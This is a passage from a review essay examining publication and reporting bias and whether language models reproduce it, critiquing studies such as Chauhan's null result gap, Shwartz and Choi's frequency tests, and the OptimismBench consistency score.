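All these corrections infer missing studies from published ones, so they can correct too much or too little. Small studies may find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as having treated sicker patients, and a correction could wrongly attribute this to selection. It could also miss selection that leaves no clear pattern. The FDA's data make it possible to check for this in the antidepressant trials. *Impact of Reporting Bias* found no asymmetry in plots of the published effects for any of the 12 drugs, even though using the FDA's data lowered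 the estimate for every one. The method of Bartoš and colleagues uses more information than such a plot, but it would not necessarily have detected all the missing trials.

### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, is concerned with what happens when software learns from this literature. So-called AI scientist systems search for papers, propose hypotheses, run experiments or simulations and write up the results. Chauhan defines the null result gap, Δ, as the difference between how successful published hypotheses look and how successful they are:

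Δ = P(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful) − P(the hypothesis is true or replicates)

Both probabilities refer to published hypotheses. For psychology, Chauhan sets the first at 92% without citing a source. He takes the second from the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 studies and replicated about 36% of them. This gives Δ = 0.56. Using the 96% that Briggs and colleagues cite for standard psychology articles would give 0.60, so the missing source makes little difference. Chauhan also roughly estimates Δ at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

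The 36% is the weaker part of the calculation, because a true hypothesis can easily fail to replicate. In the truncation example, every published paper reports a treatment that works. Suppose a new team believes the published effect of 0.5 and recruits 64 people per group, which would give it an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect were that large. Since the true effect is 0.2, its chance is only about 20%. A researcher who used replication as the measure of truth would calculate a gap of 0.80, even though none of the hypotheses is false.

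*A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* objects to treating low replication rates as evidence that the literature is full of claims about effects that don't exist. That inference relies on a simple division of hypotheses into true and false, which the essay regards as a teaching device for fields with weak tests and few real effects. An effect can be real but much smaller than the first paper claimed, or appear only under some conditions.

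Despite its name, the null result gap is better understood as a measure of overconfidence in published claims than of how many null results are missing. In the truncation example, the gap is zero if one judges truth directly, even though 83% of the studies are missing and the published effect is two and a half times too large. Missing null results, small samples and exaggerated analyses can all contribute to overconfidence. Whichever of these caused it, a wide gap between apparent success and replication is still a problem for anyone who plans to rely on a published effect.

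### The amplification index

Chauhan argues that AI scientist systems will widen the gap in three steps. A search for evidence on a hypothesis tends to find papers that support it, a language model turns mixed evidence into a confident summary, and an automated reviewer prefers fluent and novel claims. He gives each step a multiplier and calls the product the amplification index:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

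Nobody measured these multipliers in a working system. Chauhan describes them as conservative, rounded translations of findings from related research, but those findings are mostly about other effects. The 1.3 draws on evidence that language models broaden the scope of scientific claims when they summarise papers, which could happen to negative findings too. The 1.2 draws on evidence that models acting as judges favour longer answers and, in comparisons, whichever answer comes first, neither of which is a preference for positive results. The 1.4 for search rests partly on the TESS experiments, where the selection happened before any paper was written. That selection should already be included in the gap, so using it again risks counting it twice.

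The definition also makes a reduction impossible, because each multiplier must be at least 1. A system that deliberately looked for failed replications might deserve a factor of 0.6 for search, which would bring the product to 0.94. The scale of the index is also unclear. In one place, Chauhan multiplies the three factors by the gap of 0.56 and gets 1.22, which can't be a difference between two probabilities. He says that the index isn't a probability and interprets this value as a sign of saturation, but then the index can't be checked against an observed error rate.

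He replies to doubts about the numbers by saying that his argument depends only on the direction of the effect, not its size. With multipliers of 1.1 at every step, the index would still be 1.33. The claim he considers robust is the qualitative one, that a system is more likely to amplify a positive slant in the literature than to correct it unless it has access to null results, retractions and the origin of its evidence. His example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. Early papers supported it, but a large replication in 2016 found little sign of the effect. A system that retrieved only the early papers could propose new treatments based on the theory without inventing any facts.

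The TESS archive and the FDA's files both show that positive results are published more often than null ones, and neither comparison depends on Chauhan's figures. It is less certain that software adds to this bias. The replication of ego depletion was prominent enough that a competent search should find it, so the risk is greater for obscure claims that nobody has retested.

Knowing only the direction of a bias is also little help in making a decision. A doctor who knows only that journals exaggerate the benefits of antidepressants can't tell whether to reduce a new drug's reported effect by a tenth or by half. Chauhan calls for direct measurements, including tests on collections of papers with a known share of null results, which could show whether each step increases or reduces the bias.

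## Tests of whether language models reproduce the bias

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons using the language models of the time. They concluded that these models amplified the bias, meaning that the models' estimates were further from the real frequencies than the text frequencies were. The models were tiny by current standards, but few later studies seem to have compared real frequencies, text counts and model scores for the same events.

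### How often people think, breathe and die

Shwartz and Choi chose about twenty things that people do or that happen to them, and used US statistics to estimate how often each occurs in a lifetime of 78.5 years. For example, a person takes about 660 million breaths, dies once, and is murdered 0.004 times on average, because one death in 229 is a murder. They divided each number by the total to get each action's real share.

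To measure text frequency, they counted phrases such as "person is thinking" in the same Google table that Gordon and Van Durme had used. For the models, they took the scores of words that could complete a short sentence. BERT and RoBERTa fill in a blank, as in "The person is ___.", while GPT-2 predicts the word that comes after "The person is". Shwartz and Choi then rescaled the counts and each model's scores to add up to 1, and measured their distance from reality with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

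D = Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is an action's real share, q is its share in the counts or in the model's scores, and the sum runs over all actions. D is 0 if the shares match exactly. D was 2.94 for the counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so all three models appeared further from the real shares than the text counts were.

These are some of the individual shares from their appendix:

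| | Real share | Web counts | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking | 53% | 9.2% | 17% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Breathing | 24% | 0.35% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Blinking | 13% | 0.07% | 0.16% | 0 | 0 |
| Dying | almost 0 | 16% | 3.7% | 17% | 1.4% |
| Being arrested | almost 0 | 5.1% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 0.25% |
| Being murdered | almost 0 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0.13% |

Shwartz and Choi attribute the models' larger distances from reality mostly to overestimates of very rare actions. That fits RoBERTa, whose shares for dying, arrest and murder are all above the counts, but GPT-2's shares for all three are below them. GPT-2 is far from reality because it gives little weight to thinking and breathing, which dominate the distance formula. Its shares in the full table total only 4%, and most of the rest presumably went to verbs of talking, which Shwartz and Choi tested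 but left out of the table.

BERT's distance of 3.77 is harder to explain. Thinking, breathing and blinking make up 89% of the real total, and for each of them BERT's share is closer to the truth than the counts are. Talking presumably accounts for nearly all of the remaining 11%. BERT could reach 3.77 only if it gave talking almost no weight, yet "said" was one of its top ten completions. The figure is identical to GPT-2's, so it may be a misprint. RoBERTa and GPT-2 have zeros for blinking, and the formula gives an infinite distance when a model assigns no share to something that really happens. Shwartz and Choi must have dropped or adjusted those terms, which would make the two models look better than they were. The evidence of amplification therefore seems sound for RoBERTa and GPT-2, but not for BERT.

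Comparing two actions directly avoids the rescaling. People breathe about 150 billion times for every murder, but murder's share was 8.5 times that of breathing in the web counts, 2.5 times in BERT's scores, 4.6 times in GPT-2's and 9.7 times in RoBERTa's. BERT and GPT-2 still ranked murder above breathing, but by less than the web counts did, so whether a model amplifies the bias depends on which actions one compares.

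Shwartz and Choi concede that model scores aren't frequencies, although researchers often use them as a proxy for plausibility. A model could encode exactly how often people breathe and still rarely complete "The person is" with "breathing", because people rarely write that sentence. The web counts also don't measure how often words appear in the models' training text. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people, and Shwartz and Choi suggest that this is why BERT completed so many sentences with words about death.

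### Faucets, parking tickets and cereal

The same study also tested which outcomes models predict for an action. Shwartz and Choi gave three models the opening "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," and generated continuations in three ways. The original GPT continued with water running in a steady stream, the ordinary outcome. The small version of GPT-2 continued with an outbreak of fire, and the largest version with a man's blood spraying everywhere. When the opening described a man receiving a parking ticket, GPT's continuation had him pay it, while those from both versions of GPT-2 had him arrested.

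Shwartz and Choi printed only one continuation for each model and method, so these examples can't show how often the models predicted something dramatic. Some of the odd continuations may have little to do with reporting bias. In one, the man at the faucet was able to get out of a car, which suggests the model had lost track of the scene.

To get a measurable result, they used COPA, a set of multiple-choice questions about causes and effects. In one question, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model must choose whether she lost her appetite or poured milk in the bowl. They joined the event to each answer with phrases such as "as a result" and counted the answer with the lowest penalty as the model's choice. Always choosing the answer position that was more often correct would have scored 55%. The five models scored between 43% and 61%, with the largest GPT-2 scoring highest.

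Gordon and Van Durme had suggested inferring ordinary outcomes from the exceptions that writers mention, such as a dropped glass that survived. Shwartz and Choi therefore added statements such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", reasoning that a model would accept this only if losing one's appetite was the expected outcome. Accuracy fell for four of the five models. The models often ignored the word "not", and accepted a sentence about a cook who ran out of onions and whose eyes, for some reason, did not water, apparently because onions and watering eyes occur together in text.

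Later models largely overcame this weakness. In 2023, Kauf and colleagues listed COPA among the tests on which language models did well without extra training. But COPA only requires a model to rank two outcomes. If a server move causes an outage 2% of the time, a model that puts the chance at 25% still ranks the outcomes correctly and would get full marks.

### Impossible and unlikely events

Kauf and colleagues found that models had trouble even ranking two events by likelihood when both could happen. They compared the probabilities that five models gave to pairs of sentences. In 128 pairs, swapping the two participants mostly made the event impossible, as with "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models gave the possible version a higher probability 96% of the time on average. In another 129 pairs, the swap only made the event less likely, as when a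 nanny tutoring a boy becomes a boy tutoring a nanny. The models' average fell to 78% on these pairs, while people's ratings were right for 95%. Larger models did better on the second set, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, reached only 84%.

Reporting bias could explain the gap. Text almost never describes laptops buying teachers, so a model correctly gives such a sentence a low probability. Unlikely events do appear in text, and if writers over-report them, a model may learn that they are about as common as likely ones.

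Kauf and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation. The verb "bought" requires a buyer who is alive, and a model can learn this rule from text without learning how often events occur. No such rule separates nannies from boys, since both are alive. The models' probabilities also depended heavily on the individual words. The scores for a sentence and its swapped version correlated at between 0.57 and 0.95, depending on the model and the type of sentence, which wouldn't happen if plausibility mattered most. But word frequency doesn't fully explain the gap, because the average was still only 89% on a third set of sentences with more common words, such as an actor winning an award or a battle.

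If reporting bias were the main cause, the models should do worst on pairs in which the unlikely event would make a better story. The 19 pairs that most models got wrong give this idea only mixed support. A tour guide chasing a lion would make a better story, but a busboy tipping a brunette or a priest revering a vagabond would not. Other pairs contain rare words such as "milliner", and for four of them people's ratings disagreed with the official answer. Reporting bias is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it on these sentences by counting how often text reports each event.

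The good results on impossible events also depend on the choice of sentences. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) paired a sentence in which a brake gives a car a parking ticket with one in which an explorer does. The first event is impossible and the second only unlikely, but "brake" is more closely related to "car". Under certain conditions, every model they tested, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, did worse than chance on such pairs. The models seem to have given too much weight to how closely the words were related. Reporting bias can't explain these results, because nobody writes about brakes that issue tickets. Giving too much weight to related words could also produce some of the errors on unlikely events.

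All these tests used completion probabilities. Asking a model which event is more plausible can give a different answer. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) compared the two methods on the same models and found that completion probabilities were consistently informative, though less accurate than people, while most of the questions led to results at or below chance for most models. Instruction-tuning could also make completion probabilities less sensitive to plausibility. For population statistics, however, Plečko and colleagues found that asking worked better than using completion probabilities.

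### Do larger models overcome the bias?

The dispute over scale began with colour, which is easier to check than the outcomes of actions. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects has each of 11 colours. They compared the ratings with phrase counts and the predictions of 14 text-only models. "Green banana" was more than four times as common in Google Books as "yellow banana". Objects with one typical colour appeared with a colour word in 5.6% of their mentions, compared with 20% for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. One would expect this difference if writers leave out the obvious.

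The models' predictions correlated with the phrase counts at about 0.63 and with the human ratings at only 0.40 to 0.43. For objects with one typical colour, the predictions matched the human ratings about 5% worse than the counts did, averaged over all the models. The models therefore amplified the bias slightly on average, but not every model did. The best version of RoBERTa correlated with the human ratings at 0.48 for these objects, compared with 0.42 for the counts. Paik and colleagues chose the best of several prompts for each object, which probably helped the models.

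They argued that text alone limits what a model can learn about colour, because reporting bias is part of how people communicate. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to shape, material, size and which objects appear together. Labels that people had attached to objects in images matched the crowdworkers' colour ratings much better than Wikipedia did, with a correlation of 0.64 for the labels and 0.33 for Wikipedia. The colour most often linked to penguins in Wikipedia was blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species. Larger models did no better in these tests, but all the models were small.

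Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues then tested much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). They used the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color", replacing "bananas" with each object in turn, and judged the answers against the human colour ratings from Paik and colleagues. For objects with one typical colour, the most common colour in the phrase counts was right 44% of the time. With five solved examples in the prompt, the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were right 82% and 81% of the time.

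These results depended heavily on the examples. The table gives the correlations for all 521 objects (the size of GPT-3 is an outside estimate).

| | With people, no examples | With counts, no examples | With people, five examples | With counts, five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
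| PaLM, 8 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Without examples, even the largest models gave answers that matched the phrase counts more closely than people's answers. With five examples, the two largest models matched people's answers more closely, but the smaller ones did not. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of hundreds of other objects, so the large models must already have learned most of them. The examples probably made it clear that the prompt was about typical colours. A model can therefore produce biased completions even when it has learned enough to answer correctly.

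It isn't clear how the large models learned the right colours. Liu and colleagues point out that the phrase counts come from Google Books, not from the models' training text, and cover only adjacent words. Larger models might have memorised longer passages that give an object's typical colour. Or they might have learned that "most bananas" goes with "yellow" even though "banana" alone often follows "green". In either case, scale would have helped because the training text contained the correct information.

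The results are less encouraging for models that learn from images and captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that larger versions of OpenCLIP were no better at spatial relations or at telling before from after. It also estimated how rarely captions include such information. In a collection of two billion captions, about 0.1% express a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% an order in time, and 1.7% a count of objects, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. Larger models and more data improved counting, but on the measured trend, matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Negation improved only very slightly.

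Asking people for the missing details worked better. The study gave annotators the same 100 photographs with different instructions. Under the usual instructions for a well-known caption collection, only 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% described an order in time. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, the shares rose to 52% and 44%. Asking for counts and positions alone did not make annotators mention time.

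Training on more of the missing information also helped a model somewhat. The researchers trained a model further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its score on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the same number of examples but the usual 6.9% involving counting, the score rose to only 50.7%. This is modest support for targeted annotation as a remedy, because the gain was small and the counting examples came from an existing collection.

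The colour results and the caption results don't really conflict. A colour looks much the same on any object, but "before" looks different in a picture of a football match and a picture of an exam. The colour tests were also about what is typical, while the caption tests were about what a particular picture shows. Together, the results suggest that scale helps when the text contains the answer in some form, and helps much less when nearly everyone leaves it out. This conclusion is tentative because the commercial models, whose training data are secret, did much better. GPT-4o, for example, scored 95% on time and 92% on spatial relations, though its 22% on negation was below chance.

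Outcome probabilities pose a different problem from both, because text mentions outages as well as smooth moves, but in the wrong proportions. A model needs only the most common colour to get a banana's colour right, but to estimate the risk of an outage, it needs the proportion of moves that cause one.

### Newer models and real frequencies

The closest recent test of such proportions is the population benchmark by Plečko and colleagues. Even the best models did poorly on it, but low scores alone don't indicate reporting bias. To test for that, researchers would need to count how often text mentions each answer and check whether the models' errors skew toward the answers mentioned more often.

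Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for causes of death, although it would be easy to run. A researcher could give a model the 41 causes from Lichtenstein and colleagues, ask for the yearly number of deaths from each, and compare the answers with mortality statistics and news coverage. Correct answers would not rule out the bias, because mortality tables are widely available and a model could recall the right number for tornadoes while still exaggerating dramatic outcomes for which no table exists. The researcher would also need to measure how often tornadoes kill people in stories the model writes.

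The direction of the error can also be hard to predict. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compared deaths in films, as recorded on a fan-made wiki, with the ten leading causes of death in the United States in 2021. Films strongly over-represented suicide, whereas the Eugene newspaper covered it far less than homicide. A model that learned from both film summaries and newspapers could overestimate or underestimate how common suicide is, depending on the proportion of each in its training text.

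For the outcomes of everyday actions, the evidence is mostly about whether one thing can cause another. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) found that models judged causal relations more accurately when those relations occurred more often in the training text. A model may therefore be least reliable about consequences that people consider too obvious or too dull to write down. But well-documented relations may also be easier to judge for other reasons, and knowing that smoking causes lung cancer is different from knowing how many smokers get it. (Benchmarks of whether models expect success too often, such as OptimismBench, address a related question.)

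The same study shows how hard it is to measure how often texts say that one thing causes another. A search for documents saying that lung cancer causes smoking returned a passage that listed smoking among the causes of lung cancer. An automatic count would have wrongly included that passage. Researchers need an accurate count of how often a claim appears in text before they can tell whether a model has amplified that frequency.

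Asking models to state probabilities introduces other errors. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models interpret probability words as meaning higher probabilities than people do. Neither using larger models nor asking for an explanation reliably corrected this. A model that reads in a manual that failure is "unlikely" might therefore state too high a probability of failure even if the manual is accurate, and a researcher could mistake this error for reporting bias.

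The probabilities that models state can be misleading too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' stated confidence was mostly a multiple of five. If models round their estimates of outcomes in the same way, they would state a 2% risk as 0% or 5%. The paper also describes a test that compared the probabilities models stated for answers, such as country names, with how often those answers occur in a corpus. It points out that the test's target was the relative frequency of each answer, not the probability that an event is true. Judged against relative frequency, a model that stated a 25% risk of an outage because a quarter of the accounts mention one would be perfectly calibrated.

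When models write stories, they can also amplify whatever is already most common. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) compared the castes and religions of characters in stories by GPT-4 Turbo with population statistics. Minority groups made up a smaller share of the characters than of the population, and the majority was probably more dominant than in the training text. The study describes this as a winner-take-all pattern, in which a small statistical advantage leads to the near-total exclusion of other groups. Prompts that encouraged variety sometimes reduced the bias, but it remained substantial.

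If models treat outcomes the same way, which nobody seems to have tested, the effect on an estimate would depend on how often the outcome appears in text. Suppose a model squares the odds it learned from text. In the database example, outages appear in 25% of accounts, which is odds of 1 to 3. Squaring gives 1 to 9, so outages would occur in 10% of the model's stories, closer to the true 2%. In the incident reports about the software upgrade, failures appear in 80% of accounts, which is odds of 4 to 1. Squaring gives 16 to 1, so failures would occur in 94% of the stories, though the upgrade also fails only 2% of the time.

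## Whether language models expect success too often

If text contains too many successes, a language model trained on it may overestimate the chance that a new drug, company or exercise plan will succeed. There is good reason to suspect this, because failed companies often leave no record and positive results are more likely to be published. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that models inherit the scientific literature's bias toward positive results and so overestimate the chance that an experiment will succeed.

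To confirm that reporting bias makes language models expect success too often, a researcher would need cases with known results. The model's stated estimates would have to exceed the actual success rates on average, and the error would have to exist before post-training, because an error that appeared only afterwards might come from companies rewarding encouraging answers. The error should also be larger on subjects where more failures go unreported, and it should reverse where people mostly write about failures. A model could overestimate how often companies survive and underestimate how often server moves avoid an outage, so a test that averaged over both might find no error.

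### A test with two opposite questions

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for optimism without using known results. They wrote 60 short scenarios about study, work projects, business, public policy, health habits and everyday life. In one, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but feels less sure of some topics than others. Cho and Koshiyama asked each model for the probability that the student passes and, in a separate prompt, for the probability that the student does not pass. The model answered with a whole number from 0 to 100. The score for each scenario is

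score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The score is 0 if the two answers add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

Of 16 models from eight companies, 14 had positive average scores, ranging from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative averages. The models also answered 15 questions that stated the base rate, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. They repeated the stated rate, and their scores on these questions showed no offset. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the distortion arises only when a model has to estimate a probability itself.

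### What the score measures

The formula is easier to judge in another form:

score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Success and failure now have the same role, so swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. The score therefore can't distinguish a model that expects success from one that expects failure. This table gives some possible answers to a scenario where the true chance of success is 50%.

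| Type of answer | P(success) | P(failure) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Expects success too often | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Expects failure too often | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Rates whatever the question mentions as likely | 60 | 60 | +20 |
| Rates whatever the question mentions as unlikely | 40 | 40 | −20 |

More generally, suppose a model estimates the chance of success as *p* percent, but adds *a* points to the chance of whichever outcome the question mentions. Its answers are *p* + *a* for success and 100 − *p* + *a* for failure, so the score is 2*a*. Since *p* cancels out, the score is the same whether the model's estimate is 20% or 70%.

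An optimistic model could still get a positive score if its optimism affected only its answers about success. In the even-chance scenario, it might answer 70 for success and 50 for failure, which gives +20. But a model that overestimated only the chance of failure, answering 50 for success and 70 for failure, would also score +20 and count as optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example is a model that puts a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. The formula gives −15, which counts as pessimism, although the model rates success as nearly five times as likely as failure.

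Cho and Koshiyama also give the average answers of six models, which allow a better comparison. If a model adds the same number of points to both outcomes, its estimate p lies halfway between P(success) and 100 − P(failure).

| | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Score | Implied estimate of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
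| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

Sonnet is the only one of these models that counts as pessimistic, yet its implied estimate of success is higher than those of Haiku and Gemini Pro, which count as optimistic. Haiku, Gemini Pro and GPT-5.4 all rated failure as more likely than success on average. All six models' implied estimates are within 4 points of 50. Nobody can tell whether these estimates are too high or too low, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes.

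Cho and Koshiyama partly acknowledge the problem. They describe the score as a measure of internal consistency and advise readers to use it to compare models, not to judge how far a model is from the truth. They also look at the success and failure answers separately and find that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both, which they distinguish from directional optimism. But they still include it among the 14 optimistic models.

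They also checked for flattery by changing the person in the scenario to "you" or to a friend. This moved the scores of the two models tested by less than 2 points, so flattery is an unlikely cause. The result doesn't rule out a general tendency to rate whatever the question mentions as likely, because that tendency could be equally strong whoever the scenario is about.

The scores are still useful because they show that a model's estimates can be inconsistent. A manager who asked GPT-5.4-mini for the chance of success in these scenarios would get 57% on average and might infer a 43% risk of failure. If she asked for the risk of failure directly, she would get 56% on average. At least one of these two risk estimates must be wrong, though we don't know which.

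### Before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with the chat models that companies made from them. The models in each pair had the same architecture and original training on text, so post-training probably caused any difference between them.

| Model | Score before post-training | Score after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
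| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

If success stories in the training text caused the positive scores, the base models should already have scored above zero. But their scores averaged −1.5 and ranged from −33.7 to +16.1, with six above zero and five below. After post-training, the average was +6.9. The score fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs, so post-training doesn't affect every company's models in the same way.

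The positive scores of chat models therefore can't come only from the pretraining text. For Llama and Gemma, they arose mostly or entirely during post-training. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's developers rewarded helpfulness more. There are few pairs, and those within a family probably went through similar post-training, so they are not independent evidence.

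However, these results don't rule out the corpus as a cause of optimism, because the score doesn't measure optimism. A base model that gave every plan an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure would score 0.

Base models are also hard to question in this way, because they continue a text and may not follow instructions. Only about 60% of replies from the two larger Llama base models were in a usable format, and only 11% of replies from Mistral's base model were. A small base model may also give the same number whatever the question. A model that answered 33 every time would score −34, almost the same as the smallest Llama model, but the scores alone don't show whether the Llama model did this.

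Language and subject matter seem to have little effect on the score. Cho and Koshiyama tested 17 models in six languages and found that scores varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages, although earlier research had found that texts in some languages are more positive than in others. In the main test, subject area explained only 3.7% of the variation in scores. If the training text affected scores directly, the differences should arguably have been larger, for instance between business, where many failures go unrecorded, and exams, where schools record every result. But a model learns from many languages and subjects at once, which could even out such differences.

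The comparison shows that post-training can change a model's answers by tens of points. A researcher who finds that a chatbot is too optimistic therefore can't blame its training text without also testing the base model.

### Learners, defendants and software agents

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's estimates of the probability that a learner would complete the next step of a task correctly with learners' actual results. On average, the estimates were 33 percentage points too high with a simple prompt and 47 points too high when the prompt included more context.

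The estimates also barely correlated with which steps a learner got right, at 0.03 with the simple prompt and 0.10 with more context. Another model, WizardLM-2, overestimated the learners too.

Reporting bias is one possible explanation, because textbooks and worked examples mostly show correct steps. But GPT-4.1 may have estimated how easy the step was for a capable solver instead of how likely this learner was to get it right. Both models had also gone through post-training, so the study can't separate the effects of post-training from those of the pretraining text.

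A less clear case of apparent optimism comes from Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*. They had data on 1,003 people arrested on drug-related charges in Washington, DC, and asked GPT-4o-mini whether each would re-offend. The model predicted that none would. This may not be optimism, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how likely the model considered each outcome. If every defendant had a 40% chance of another arrest, "no" would be the best guess for each one, even though about 400 of them would be arrested again.

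Errors can be much smaller when the prompt includes results from similar cases. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked models to estimate how often an AI agent would succeed on cybersecurity tests, given a description of the agent and the success rates of other agents on the same tests. The estimates were well calibrated, with errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. This fits OptimismBench's finding that the offset vanished when the question stated the base rate. The *Scalable Delphi* result doesn't show what the models would have estimated from their training alone.

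### Predicting the results of experiments

Social science experiments offer a larger set of known results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to answer each version of a survey as various Americans might, and took the difference between its answers to two versions as the predicted effect. These predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasts did.

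A high correlation doesn't rule out exaggeration, because the correlation would stay the same if the model doubled every predicted effect. The final version of the work reported that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. It also found that correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online by the model's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain the model's success.

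The overestimates are consistent with a model that learned from inflated published effects. But they might also arise because simulated participants react to a message more uniformly than real people, who may skim it or be distracted. Exaggerating effects can even make a model too pessimistic, as when a message reduces support for the policy it was meant to promote and the model overestimates the drop.

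Newer models seem to exaggerate less when they forecast effects directly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans that economists had registered before their studies, nearly all of which were randomised experiments. She compared the forecasts with results that became public only after each model's reported training cutoff. The main sample contains 1,459 forecasts for 36 papers. For GPT-6 Astra, which had the latest cutoff, she could use 862 forecasts for 21 papers.

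Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. Its average squared error was 47% lower than if it had always predicted no effect, and 39% lower than if it had always predicted the average effect in the other papers. GPT-5.1, an older model, had a larger error on the same papers but still did better than both of these simple rules.

These errors are absolute values, so they don't show whether the forecasts were too high on average. Vivalt also fitted a straight line to the forecasts and results, and its slope was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the three newest models. If the line predicts results from forecasts, the forecasts slightly exaggerated the differences between effects. An effect forecast to be 0.10 larger than another turned out to be only about 0.09 larger. The slope doesn't show whether all the forecasts were too high by a similar amount.

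The choice of questions may also hide some overestimation. Vivalt's method produced 14,103 questions from the registered plans, but it could not match most of them to a single number in the papers. Researchers are less likely to write up null results, so the unmatched questions may include many where the effect was small or zero. If the models predicted substantial effects for those too, the test would have missed the error. Vivalt warns that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast.

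Two other results are harder to interpret. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature. An accuracy figure doesn't show which way the errors went, and publication tends to filter out null results, so a model that expected every treatment to work could do well on these experiments. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. They recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, and the effect sizes were distorted.

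### Clinical trials and new businesses

Clinical trials would make a good test of the hypothesis, because researchers must often register a trial before they know its outcome. In April 2026, Lee proposed taking 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. Several language models would estimate each trial's chance of success using only what people knew at the start, such as the drug, the disease and the design. Lee expects the models to overestimate the chances of trials that went on to fail. No results seem to have appeared yet.

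One of his main measures is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen successful trial above a randomly chosen failed one. This measure would not detect optimism, because it stays the same if the model adds 20 points to every estimate. The estimates for failed trials alone could also be misleading. If 40% of the trials succeeded and a model gave every trial a 40% chance of success, its estimates for the failed trials would look optimistic even though it had the base rate exactly right. A clearer measure is the average estimate over all the trials minus the share that succeeded.

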